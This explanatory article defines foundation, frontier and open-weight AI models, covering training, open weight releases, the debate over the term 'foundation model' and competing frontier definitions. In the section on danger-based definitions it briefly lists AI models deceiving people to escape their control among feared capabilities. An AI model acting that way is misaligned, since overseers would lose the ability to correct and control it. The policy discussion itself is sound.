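# Frontier, foundation and open-weight AI models: what the terms mean and how a leading model becomes a common base

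## What do the three terms describe?

Researchers, companies and lawmakers use three labels for large artificial intelligence (AI) models. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. An open-weight model is one with weights that the public can download. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Some models fit all three descriptions, but many fit only one or two.

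### What a model is and how developers make one

Large AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units arranged in layers and connected to each other. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. When someone types a question into a chatbot, software converts the text to numbers and passes them through the network, where each layer multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results. The network's final numbers determine the next word of the answer. An algorithm sets the weights, not a programmer. They start out more or less random, and during training the algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with real examples and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

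The finished weights are stored as computer files. *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the current flagship model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the weights plus a much smaller number of other learned values. At one byte per parameter, the files total 2.8 terabytes, far too large for a laptop to run but small enough for a company to copy over the internet in a day.

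Pretraining is the first stage of making a model and usually takes the most computing. The developer feeds the network text, and often images and sound. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the network usually learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. A network that predicts well across so much material has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, although nobody taught it these separately. The result is a base model. It can continue almost any text, but it is awkward to use because it may follow a question with more questions, as many lists of questions do.

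Post-training turns the base model into something people can work with. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from automatically checking whether the answer is right.

This second stage can add a lot of capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, compared the two using results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long tasks at a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose only from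 47% to 52%. The extra training seems to have helped much more with long tasks than with difficult questions.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. Developers use it as part of post-training, and outsiders use it to adapt a model that someone else made, for instance by training it on a large collection of radiological images. It costs little compared with pretraining because the starting weights already hold most of what the new model needs. OpenAI made the early ChatGPT models by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The original model may also come from another country. SEA-LION v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages released in Singapore in late 2025, is based on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to People's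 Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

In distillation, a developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to questions and trains a "student" model, usually a smaller one, to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because the method depends on a teacher, it cannot directly produce a model better than the best existing ones. But the developer does not need access to the teacher's weights, so keeping a model's weights private does not by itself stop others from reproducing its abilities.

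Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) rather than as a rate per second. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months, perform a total of 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute is only a loose guide to a model's quality, because a developer with better data or methods can get a better model from the same number of operations. It also excludes the computing needed to run the model once people are using it, which can be considerable. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, took an average of 45 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's tests.

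### How people reach a model

A developer can keep a model entirely in-house, as Google did with Flamingo. More often, the public reaches the model through a service. The weights sit on computers run by the developer or a partner, and users send requests and get answers back. The service may be an app such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters, or an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, though the weights stay on the same computers. A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through such services.

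A developer can instead publish the weights. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own or rented machines, fine-tune it, and keep sensitive data away from outside companies. But not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with roughly 20 billion parameters, will run on a good personal computer, but Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a cluster of expensive chips, so most people who use it will still go through a company's service.

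That company does not have to be Moonshot, which is a real difference. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) noted in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that the coming release of the weights would let other organisations host and modify the model. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

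Whoever runs a closed model's service can also change it, restrict it or switch it off. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. No government could withdraw model files that people in many countries had already copied.

### Three labels, three questions

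"Foundation" describes what a model can be used for. Stanford researchers introduced the term in 2021, and Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, writes that it emphasizes the model's place in the supply chain, as a base for other models and applications. The term doesn't depend on how the model compares with its competitors, so a small, mediocre model qualifies if people can adapt it to many tasks.

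"Frontier" describes how a model ranks today. Definitions differ, but most, like Schuett's, treat the term as relative to existing capabilities. People often look at rankings that combine many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. One such ranking, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), had Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November 2026, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. The top model therefore depends on the test. It is easier to agree on a leading group, and "frontier" usually refers to that group.

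"Open-weight" describes who holds a copy of a model's weights. It is a narrower claim than "open source", which properly requires more than the weights. Many people use the two terms interchangeably, though. For example, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) uses "open source" primarily to mean open weights.

The table sorts five systems on these questions. The date beside each name is that of its debut.

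| Model | What can it serve as? | How does it rank? | Who holds the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | A base for many uses | First on Artificial Analysis' index on 17 November 2026 | Not the public: closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, October 2026) | A base for many uses | Near the top at its debut; further down by 17 November 2026 | Anyone who downloads them, since early November 2026 |
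| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, August 2025) | A base for many uses, on modest hardware | Never at the frontier | Anyone who downloads them, since its debut |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | A base for many uses | At the frontier in March 2023; far behind it by November 2026 | Not the public: closed |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, May 2024) | A tool for one field, the structure of biological molecules | Outside the rankings, which cover general-purpose models | Google DeepMind, and academic researchers who obtain them on request |

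AlphaFold 3 is hard to classify. It predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them, which is very useful to biologists, but nobody can adapt it to draft a contract or write software, so it is not a foundation model in the usual sense. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless class it as general-purpose AI because people can use models of this type for various tasks within biology, such as finding where a drug might attach to a protein. What counts as "many different tasks" is a matter of judgement, but a chess program, which they give as an example of narrow AI, would clearly not qualify.

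The smallest model in the table, gpt-oss-20b, was never a frontier model, but it can still be used as a base. OpenAI released it alongside a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, when the leading closed models were ahead of even the best open-weight ones.

Of the three answers, only the one about rank can change without anyone touching the model. GPT-4's original weights are the same numbers that they were in March 2023, and a copy of them could do today whatever it could do then. It left the frontier because other models overtook it. Kimi K3.1 Pro began to slip within weeks. At its debut on 23 October 2026 it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, though Franzen counted it fourth. By 17 November three models stood above Opus 5.5 itself. (Positions within one listing are a safer guide here than points across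 two, because the scores of unchanged models can move as well: Opus 5.5 had 58 points in October and 59 in November.)

The same turnover appears in a second ranking, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which also combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot on 23 October. By the time Hong (2026) tested the next generation in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced them at the top. A statement that a model is "a frontier model" therefore needs a date.

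A closed model becomes open-weight only when someone releases its weights, and it cannot then become closed again. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed for its first days, when people could use it through an app and API but Moonshot had only promised the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company then posted them on Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files. This made the model open-weight without changing its abilities. A developer can release a model's weights at any time, even years after its debut. Thieves could in principle release them too, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.

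Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Hugging Face can remove a model's page, which will stop casual users from finding it, but copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere keep working. A developer who discovers a flaw also cannot make people who hold copies install the fix. The developer can keep its next version closed, but the old weights stay in circulation.

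## What makes a model a foundation model?

The term "foundation model" dates from August 2021, when more than a hundred people at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a long study of models that they thought were changing the whole field of AI. The study defined a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt "to a wide range of downstream tasks". Downstream tasks are whatever people use the model for after its initial training, such as summarising contracts or sorting customers' complaints. The study's examples included Google's 2018 model BERT, which analyses text; OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which writes text; and OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with captions.

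The definition sets no minimum size or level of skill, and it leaves out who can get hold of the model.

### The parts of the definition

Self-supervision is the easiest part of the definition to make precise. In ordinary supervised training, people label the examples by hand. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s, came with a category for each picture. Labels cost money, which limited how much data anyone could use. In self-supervised training, software creates the exercises from the data itself. To train the language model BERT, software hid words in ordinary sentences (Bommasani and colleagues give the example "I like ___ sprouts") and compared the network's guess with the missing word. Any text works, so a developer can use as much as it can collect. The definition includes the word "generally", so it also allows for models trained in other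 ways.

"At scale" refers to the large amount of computing and data, which Bommasani and colleagues say made foundation models powerful. They attribute this scale to faster chips, a growing supply of data, and the Transformer, a network design that suits chips doing many calculations in parallel. They say transfer learning made these models possible. This older method trains a network on one task and reuses what it learned on another, and computer vision researchers had been using it with ImageNet for about a decade.

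People can adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which changes the weights, or by prompting it, which doesn't. A prompt is a description of the task in ordinary language, sometimes with a few worked examples. BERT usually needed fine-tuning for each new task, whereas GPT-3 could do many tasks passably from a prompt alone.

The definition gives no measure of how broad "broad data" must be, and most of the later disagreement about which models qualify comes from this gap.

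### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues sum up the importance of foundation models in two words, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. Homogenization means that more and more applications rely on the same methods, and eventually on the same few models.

They trace both through the history of AI. In the machine learning of the 1990s, a program learned a task from examples, but for difficult material such as photographs an expert still had to write code that picked out the useful features, like edges and corners. Deep learning, which took off around 2010, removed that step because large neural networks found the features themselves. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor GPT-2, could pick up a new task from its prompt, an ability called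 in-context learning that its developers had neither trained for nor expected. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, gives the example of arithmetic. GPT-3 could complete "4+5 =" although nobody had trained it to add, but its accuracy fell below 80% once the numbers had three digits.

The field became more uniform as researchers came to share learning algorithms across many applications, then network designs, and by 2021 the trained models themselves. Almost all the best language-processing systems of that year were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT. An improvement to one of those models could benefit every system built on it, but a flaw could also spread to all of them. Emergence, in which a model gains abilities nobody designed, makes this risk worse because nobody has a full list of those abilities or of the ways they fail. Developers who build on the model inherit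 both the abilities and the failures.

Schneider points out that new systems may come to depend on a few datasets or organisations, as well as on a few models. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), a project that maps how AI datasets, models and products depend on each other, includes the example of the Pile, a collection of text that EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft, Stanford, Tsinghua and Yandex all used to train models. Two products built on different foundation models could therefore share a fault that came from the same text.

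### Choosing the name

The Stanford group found something wrong with each of the existing terms. Bommasani and Liang explain in *Reflections on Foundation Models* that "language model" left out images and other data, "self-supervised model" described only the training objective, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything interesting happened after pretraining. The group then listed new names, including "base model", "platform model", "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". After several weeks of debate and a tournament open to everyone at the new Center for Research on Foundation Models, they settled on "foundation model", though it was not everyone's favourite.

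The group rejected "general-purpose model" because it made the models sound finished. They wanted a word for something that people build first and that has little use until they build on it. "Foundation" conveyed this, and also suggested that someone should check that the model was sound. European lawmakers later chose "general-purpose AI model" for their closest legal category.

They also avoided "foundational" because they thought it implied that the models supply fundamental principles, as a foundational text does for a discipline. A foundation is only the bottom of a building, and it can be a bad one. Bommasani and Liang note that English speakers talk about "shaky foundations" but would be unlikely to call something "shaky and foundational". They also admit that many people found "foundational model" more natural to say.

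### Adaptable, or actually in use as a base?

The Stanford study uses "foundation" in two senses. Its formal definition covers any model that people can adapt to many tasks, whether or not they have done so. But when Bommasani and colleagues explain the name, they write that a foundation model "serves as the common basis from which many task-specific models are built", which is true only if people have already built those models. Bommasani and Liang allow for both senses when they write of the function that the models "(are intended to) serve".

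People could adapt BERT to many tasks as soon as Google had trained it in 2018, so it met the formal definition of a foundation model from the start. But it became the usual starting point for language research only after 2019, through a change in researchers' habits rather than in the model's weights.

If "foundation" means "adaptable", a model's status is settled when its training ends, because its adaptability comes from what it has learned. Better adaptation methods may widen its uses somewhat, but the number of people who use it makes no difference. If "foundation" means "in use as a base", a model can become a foundation years after its release and stop being one when developers move to something newer. Some adaptable models never become foundations in this second sense. Google kept Flamingo in-house, for example, so outsiders could not build on it.

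The two senses also need different evidence. Adaptability is shown by testing a model on a range of tasks, and use as a base by counting what depends on it. *Ecosystem Graphs* does the counting by looking for "hubs", meaning datasets, models or services on which many others directly depend. Google's PaLM model and the programming interface to ChatGPT were both hubs in 2023. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of scientific papers, assesses adaptability and use separately. It first lists 1,629 foundation models released by 2024, which qualify because people can efficiently adapt and reuse them, regardless of how many have done so. It then measures adoption using more than 1.4 million passages that cite these models, labelled by whether the scientists applied the model as it was, customised it, or only mentioned it.

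Most definitions of "foundation model" since 2021 have followed the formal one, so it makes sense to keep the term for that meaning. "Common base" more clearly describes a model that many people have in fact built on.

### How broad is broad enough?

Anyone deciding which models a rule covers needs a way to judge breadth. In an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) tried to turn the Stanford definition into one that regulators could apply. They suggested that data are broad if they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, easily qualifies because people write about almost everything online, but a set of weather records does not. They judged the range of a model's uses in the same way. A large language model clearly has a wide range, while a model that only generates music has a much narrower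 one.

This works at the extremes but gives no cut-off between them. Farmers, airlines, power companies and flood planners all use weather forecasts, so someone could argue that forecasting counts as many economically useful tasks. Anderljung and colleagues saw that their terms were vague and considered replacing them with a list. A regulator could name designs, such as Transformer-based language models, or behaviours, such as competently answering questions on many topics. Lists are easier to apply, but a list of designs goes out of date when developers change designs, and a list of behaviours needs someone to decide what "competently" means. Anderljung and colleagues found none of the options fully satisfying.

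Another reason they leaned towards a strict reading was that they wanted to identify models whose broad abilities might include dangerous ones, and weather models did not worry them. Scientists, by contrast, generally want to know whether one pretrained model can save them from training a new one for every problem in their field, and breadth within the field is enough for that. The Stanford group took this broader view from the beginning. Bommasani and Liang count models of proteins, molecules and speech as foundation models, and say that large language models are only the best-known members of the class.

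Later papers in individual fields have changed the definition in different ways. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025), a review for particle physicists, includes any machine learning model whose learned representation of the data gives a better final result on a later task than starting from scratch. That would include almost any successfully pretrained model, even one that helps with only a single task. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) is stricter than Stanford on one point, because it requires self-supervised or unsupervised training, which Stanford treats only as the usual method. *Graph Foundation Models* (2025), a survey of models for data about networks of connected items, calls its subject "specialized foundation models", which sounds like a contradiction if "broad" means covering all subjects.

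A more exact approach is to say which tasks a model is meant to cover and then judge it against those. McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, do this mathematically. They write 𝒳 for the possible inputs, 𝒯 for the tasks of interest and 𝒴 for the possible answers. A model has "any-task inference" if there is a procedure

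P: 𝒳 × 𝒯 → 𝒫(𝒴),

where 𝒫(𝒴) is the set of probability distributions over the answers. In other words, the user supplies any input together with any task from the chosen set, and gets back a probability for each possible answer with no further training. The input might be a patient's medical record and the task "will this patient be back in hospital within 30 days?"

A foundation model does not have to take written instructions. Some models of health records cannot be prompted at all. Instead, they simulate many possible continuations of a patient's record, and users count how often the event they want to predict occurs. If it occurs in 120 of 1,000 simulated futures, the estimated probability is 12%. McDermott and colleagues count such a model as a foundation model, alongside chatbots, although it models only patient records.

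Under their definition, anyone who makes a claim about a model must specify 𝒯. McDermott and colleagues allow a set that contains only one task, but call it neither interesting nor useful. The definition also doesn't require good answers, so a model that performs terribly on every task still has any-task inference. The definition cannot settle how large or varied 𝒯 must be for a model to count as a foundation model. That remains a matter of judgement, but specifying 𝒯 makes the judgement explicit.

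A protein or weather model can reasonably be called a foundation model *for proteins* or *for weather* if people can adapt it to many tasks within that field. Scientists tend to name the field this way in their paper titles. Without the qualifier, most readers will expect a model that works across many fields. AlphaFold 3 is a doubtful case even with the qualifier, because Google DeepMind trained it for one main job.

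### Does a chat model still count?

Bommasani and colleagues call foundation models "incomplete" and "unfinished", which fits a base model much better than a polished chatbot. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, Percy Liang, the centre's director, similarly says the model is "just the foundation, it's not the entire house". On that reading, post-training would turn a foundation model into something else.

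The Stanford study does not follow this consistently, however. A footnote says that developers can train one foundation model starting from another, and gives the example of Codex, a programming model that OpenAI made from GPT-3. Codex would not qualify if further training ended a model's status as a foundation model. Shoker and colleagues use the term even more loosely. They say at the outset that they will use "foundation model" for both base and fine-tuned models, but a few paragraphs later they describe the ChatGPT models as fine-tuned *on* foundation models, as if the ChatGPT models were not foundation models themselves.

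In current use, the term "foundation model" includes post-trained models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a Stanford-led scoring of how much developers disclose, gave Claude 2 as an example, and Anthropic offered that model to the public only in post-trained form. This use is consistent with the formal definition, because a chat model has learned from broad data and its users adapt it to new tasks by prompting it. Many chat models can also be fine-tuned. Some companies are called both foundation model developers and frontier model developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, among other companies.

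Prompting has become so common that some researchers now question whether the term should cover models that need fine-tuning. McDermott and colleagues limit their study to models that don't need it, which excludes BERT, the first example in the Stanford definition. They do not deny that BERT is a foundation model in the older sense, but they argue that immediate use on a wide range of tasks best captures the idea today. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), published a month earlier, still lists BERT among the early and influential examples and defines foundation models by the breadth of what they learn in pretraining, not by size alone. Stanford HAI's *What are Foundation Models?*, a glossary entry from the institute that houses the centre, gives their size as "typically billions of parameters", while BERT's larger version had about 340 million.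 No new standard definition has emerged, and most authors still quote the sentence from 2021.

### The dispute over the name

Some researchers objected to the name as soon as Stanford announced it, and one complaint was that it overstated the models' importance. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021), a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, argued that "foundation" suggested a basis for AI research as a whole, a status that people had earlier claimed for logic and expert systems. He did not object to the technique, and his own group had used it in 2014, pretraining a network on ImageNet and fine-tuning it to detect objects. At the Stanford workshop, he had called the models "castles in the air" because they learned language without any contact with the physical world it describes.

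Bommasani and Liang replied that the word describes a model's role in a larger system, and that they did not believe these models alone were the foundation of AI. They added that some foundation models learn from more than text, including CLIP and MERLOT, which trained on YouTube videos. Their reply answers Malik's broad reading of the name well, but later writers have not always kept the distinction. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, attacked the description of such models as "foundational", a word the Stanford group had deliberately avoided.

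Marcus and Davis (2021) argued in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* that these models were too unreliable to serve as a foundation. Programmers can build a word processor on an operating system because the system stores and retrieves files almost perfectly. GPT-3 was far less reliable. When they gave it a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." Some of their other examples are out of date. They wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use databases, but current models routinely handle both. The comparison with an operating system holds up better, since the same model can still give different answers to the same question.

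The Stanford researchers and their critics agreed that the models had not been shown to be reliable. Liang told Tech Brew that they were "shaky foundations", and Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they could not say whether the foundation was trustworthy. Marcus and Davis asked why, in that case, anyone would choose such a grand name. The Stanford researchers replied that calling something a foundation draws attention to the need to inspect it. Engineers may hear the word that way, but in everyday speech a foundation is usually something people can rely on, so the critics seem to have been right about the impression the name would give.

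They also thought the name made the models sound inevitable. Marcus and Davis quote Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who called the branding a brilliant "PR stunt" for this reason. The linguist Emily Bender asked whether "Don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions about how to use the models responsibly. Bommasani and Liang agreed that the current course was not inevitable. They called for changes in how companies collect data and share access, but their plan was still to develop the models better rather than do without them.

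The other complaint was that a new name would let the models escape criticism already made under the old one. In March 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published a paper on the dangers of large language models, covering their environmental cost, the prejudices in their training data and their fluent but possibly meaningless text. Google had dismissed Gebru in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper. Five months after the paper came out, Stanford introduced the term "foundation models" for a class made up mostly of large language models. Tech Brew reported that some critics saw the new term as an attempt to separate the models from past criticism, and AI Now later also pointed to the timing.

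Bommasani and Liang accepted that the new term might cause people to overlook earlier history and criticism. They answered that authors should supply that context, and that the name makes the criticism more serious, because a fault in a model matters more when many systems are built on it. At least some of the earlier criticism did carry over. In a response published by Stanford CRFM (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio noted that the term was a new name for existing models, and applied the earlier warnings to the Stanford group's plans for education. "Large language model" also stayed in everyday use, so the earlier work remained easy to find.

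Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the March 2021 paper, was still objecting to the term "foundation model" in June 2022. AI Now cites a tweet in which she told newcomers that it was not a recognised term in machine learning and that researchers had generally said "base model". Stanford's term has since become standard in fields as different as particle physics and brain imaging. "Base model" now mostly means a model before post-training.

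## What makes a model a frontier model?

No definition of "frontier model" is as widely accepted as Stanford's definition of "foundation model". Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, compared the definitions in use in November 2026 and concluded that there was still no consensus. Some definitions are based on how a model compares with its competitors, others on whether it could be dangerous, and legal definitions are often based on the amount of computing used to train it.

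The word "frontier" was applied to technology long before these definitions. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a short history of the phrase, quotes a 1955 American article that called guided missiles "frontier technology". Its earliest examples of "frontier AI" date from 2018. Several come from Chinese news sources, and they refer to advanced AI research in general. The more precise definitions came in 2023, when researchers began to propose special rules for the most capable models and had to say which models they meant.

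### Definitions based on danger

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and deceiving people to escape their control. They said they did not know where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities.

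Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities because they wanted developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it and let outside experts examine it. Those duties have to start before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. If the rules applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities, a developer who never looked for any would never have to follow them. Anderljung and colleagues also thought that such capabilities could appear unexpectedly as models improved, and that testers could miss them.

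The word "could" has no obvious limit on its own. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that regulators presume danger in any next-generation model that advances the state of the art, and initially look for such models among those trained with very large amounts of compute. In practice, a definition based on danger at first covers the most advanced models. Anderljung and colleagues expected that once regulators had seen some dangerous models, they could recognise training runs likely to produce another, even one less advanced than the best models of the time.

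In 2023 this definition mostly described future models. Four months after GPT-4's release, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the foundation models already in use posed risks but did not yet appear to have capabilities as dangerous as those they had in mind.

Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI, even very dangerous ones. They cite an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would suit such systems better, because the people who build or redirect them intend the harm or can at least foresee it. Their own proposals were for models that might acquire a dangerous ability without anyone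 having planned it. However, they did count a foundation model as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it into a severe threat in a single narrow field.

This makes sense as a way to divide work between regulators, but it leaves some dangerous things out of the category, so "frontier" does not mean "most dangerous".

Anderljung and colleagues said that their definition was too imprecise for use in regulation, but the British government still adopted it, at least as a description. The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. According to Making Science Public, the announcement of the new name used wording from a blog post that three of the paper's authors had published in July.

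### Definitions based on rank

Two months before that paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had "loosely" defined frontier models by comparing them with other models. Under its definition, a frontier model is close to, or above, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and differs from other models in its scale, its design, or its mix of abilities and behaviours. An exact copy of a leading model would meet only the first condition.

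Both conditions are there because of risk. A more capable model can do more kinds of task, and so more kinds of harm, and researchers understand an unfamiliar model less well. Seven people co-wrote both this paper and the July one, so the two definitions are better seen as two attempts at the same problem than as competing views. Shevlane and colleagues treat a model's rank as a warning sign of danger, while Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by their danger and use rank to identify them.

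The later Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, also define frontier AI by rank. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the definition, which does not mention danger and covers general-purpose models and systems that are good at many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Schuett counts 16 original signatories, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later.

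The companies' commitments address danger as a second step. The companies agreed to set risk thresholds and explain how they would keep each model below them. According to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. So a model's rank determines whether a company has to examine it, and what the company may do with the model depends on the result. This avoids having to judge in advance which models "could" be dangerous.

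A strict reading of "match or exceed" would exclude the second-best model in the world, but most people read it less strictly. Schuett, who adopts the Seoul wording, treats it as similar to the looser definition from Shevlane and colleagues. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, they at first used an even narrower definition. According to Making Science Public, they described frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". No existing model can exceed all existing models, so this definition could only cover future ones.

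### The Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule

The Frontier Model Forum now generally uses "frontier AI" to mean the general-purpose models that make up the state of the art, a group that changes over time. For membership, it defines a frontier model more exactly, as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months".

The rule is easier to follow with symbols. Write s(M) for the score of model M and d(M) for the date on which its developer widely deployed it. On date t, M is a frontier model if

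s(M) > s(N) for every other model N with d(N) ≤ t − 12 months.

Importantly, the comparison excludes newer models. The example below uses three invented models and assumes that every earlier model scored below 50 and that no better one follows.

| Model | Score | Widely deployed | Frontier model under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50 | 1 January 2025 | Until 1 July 2026 |
| Birch | 60 | 1 July 2025 | Still one, with no end date |
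| Cedar | 55 | 1 March 2026 | Until 1 July 2026 |

When Cedar comes out in March 2026, only Alder, of the other two models, has been available for a year. Cedar counts as a frontier model because it scores 55 to Alder's 50, even though Birch scored 60 eight months earlier. Alder still counts too, because Birch has not been out long enough to disqualify it. On 1 July 2026, Birch has been out for a year, and the score to beat rises from 50 to 60. Alder and Cedar both stop being frontier models that day, Alder exactly 12 months after a better model came out and Cedar after only four months as a frontier model.

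If Cedar's developer had waited until 30 June, Cedar would have counted as a frontier model for only one day, and a day later it would not have counted at all. A new model can therefore be up to about a year behind the leader and still qualify. Birch remains a frontier model until 12 months after somebody widely deploys a better one, or indefinitely if nobody does.

The Frontier Model Forum says it deliberately made the rule broader than "current state of the art" so that more organisations with something to contribute could take part. That is reasonable for a membership rule, because a company that led in January and came third in June still knows a lot about testing advanced models. But the Forum's aim is also a reason not to treat the rule as a general definition, since a group that wants members has different needs from a buyer who wants to know which models are best.

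Anyone applying the rule to real models must decide which tests to use and how to combine the results. The example gave each model one score, but the actual rule refers only to "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". Suppose that Alder's 50 is the average of 40 in programming and 60 in science, and that Cedar's 55 is the average of 70 and 40. Cedar scores higher if the tests have equal weight, but if science counts double, Alder has 53.3 and Cedar has 50, so Cedar does not qualify as a frontier model. Cedar also fails if a new model has to win on every test, but passes if winning on one is enough. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged the same difficulty with their "average capabilities", which they said would need many judgement calls about which evaluations to include and how to weight them.

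The "or" also seems to allow a model with unremarkable benchmark scores to qualify if it does better than older models on tests of, say, its ability to attack computer systems. The rule would then depend partly on danger again, not only on rank.

"Widely deployed" has become harder to interpret since the Forum's founding. In a May memo for the American think tank Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were offering their latest models only to selected companies and organisations, because the models were so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. If such a limited release does not count as wide deployment, the 12 months never start for these models, and the weaker models they have overtaken keep their frontier status for longer.

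### Where the definitions disagree

For the best public model of the moment, the choice of definition rarely matters. It does in the three cases below.

| Definition | A top model that is not dangerous | A top model that is never released | An open-weight model eight months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be dangerous (July 2023) | Only until tests rule out danger | Yes, if it could be dangerous | Yes, if it could be dangerous |
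| Close to the best, and different (May 2023) | Yes | Yes | Depends on what "close" means |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Yes | Yes | No, if read strictly |
| Forum's membership rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, for about four months |

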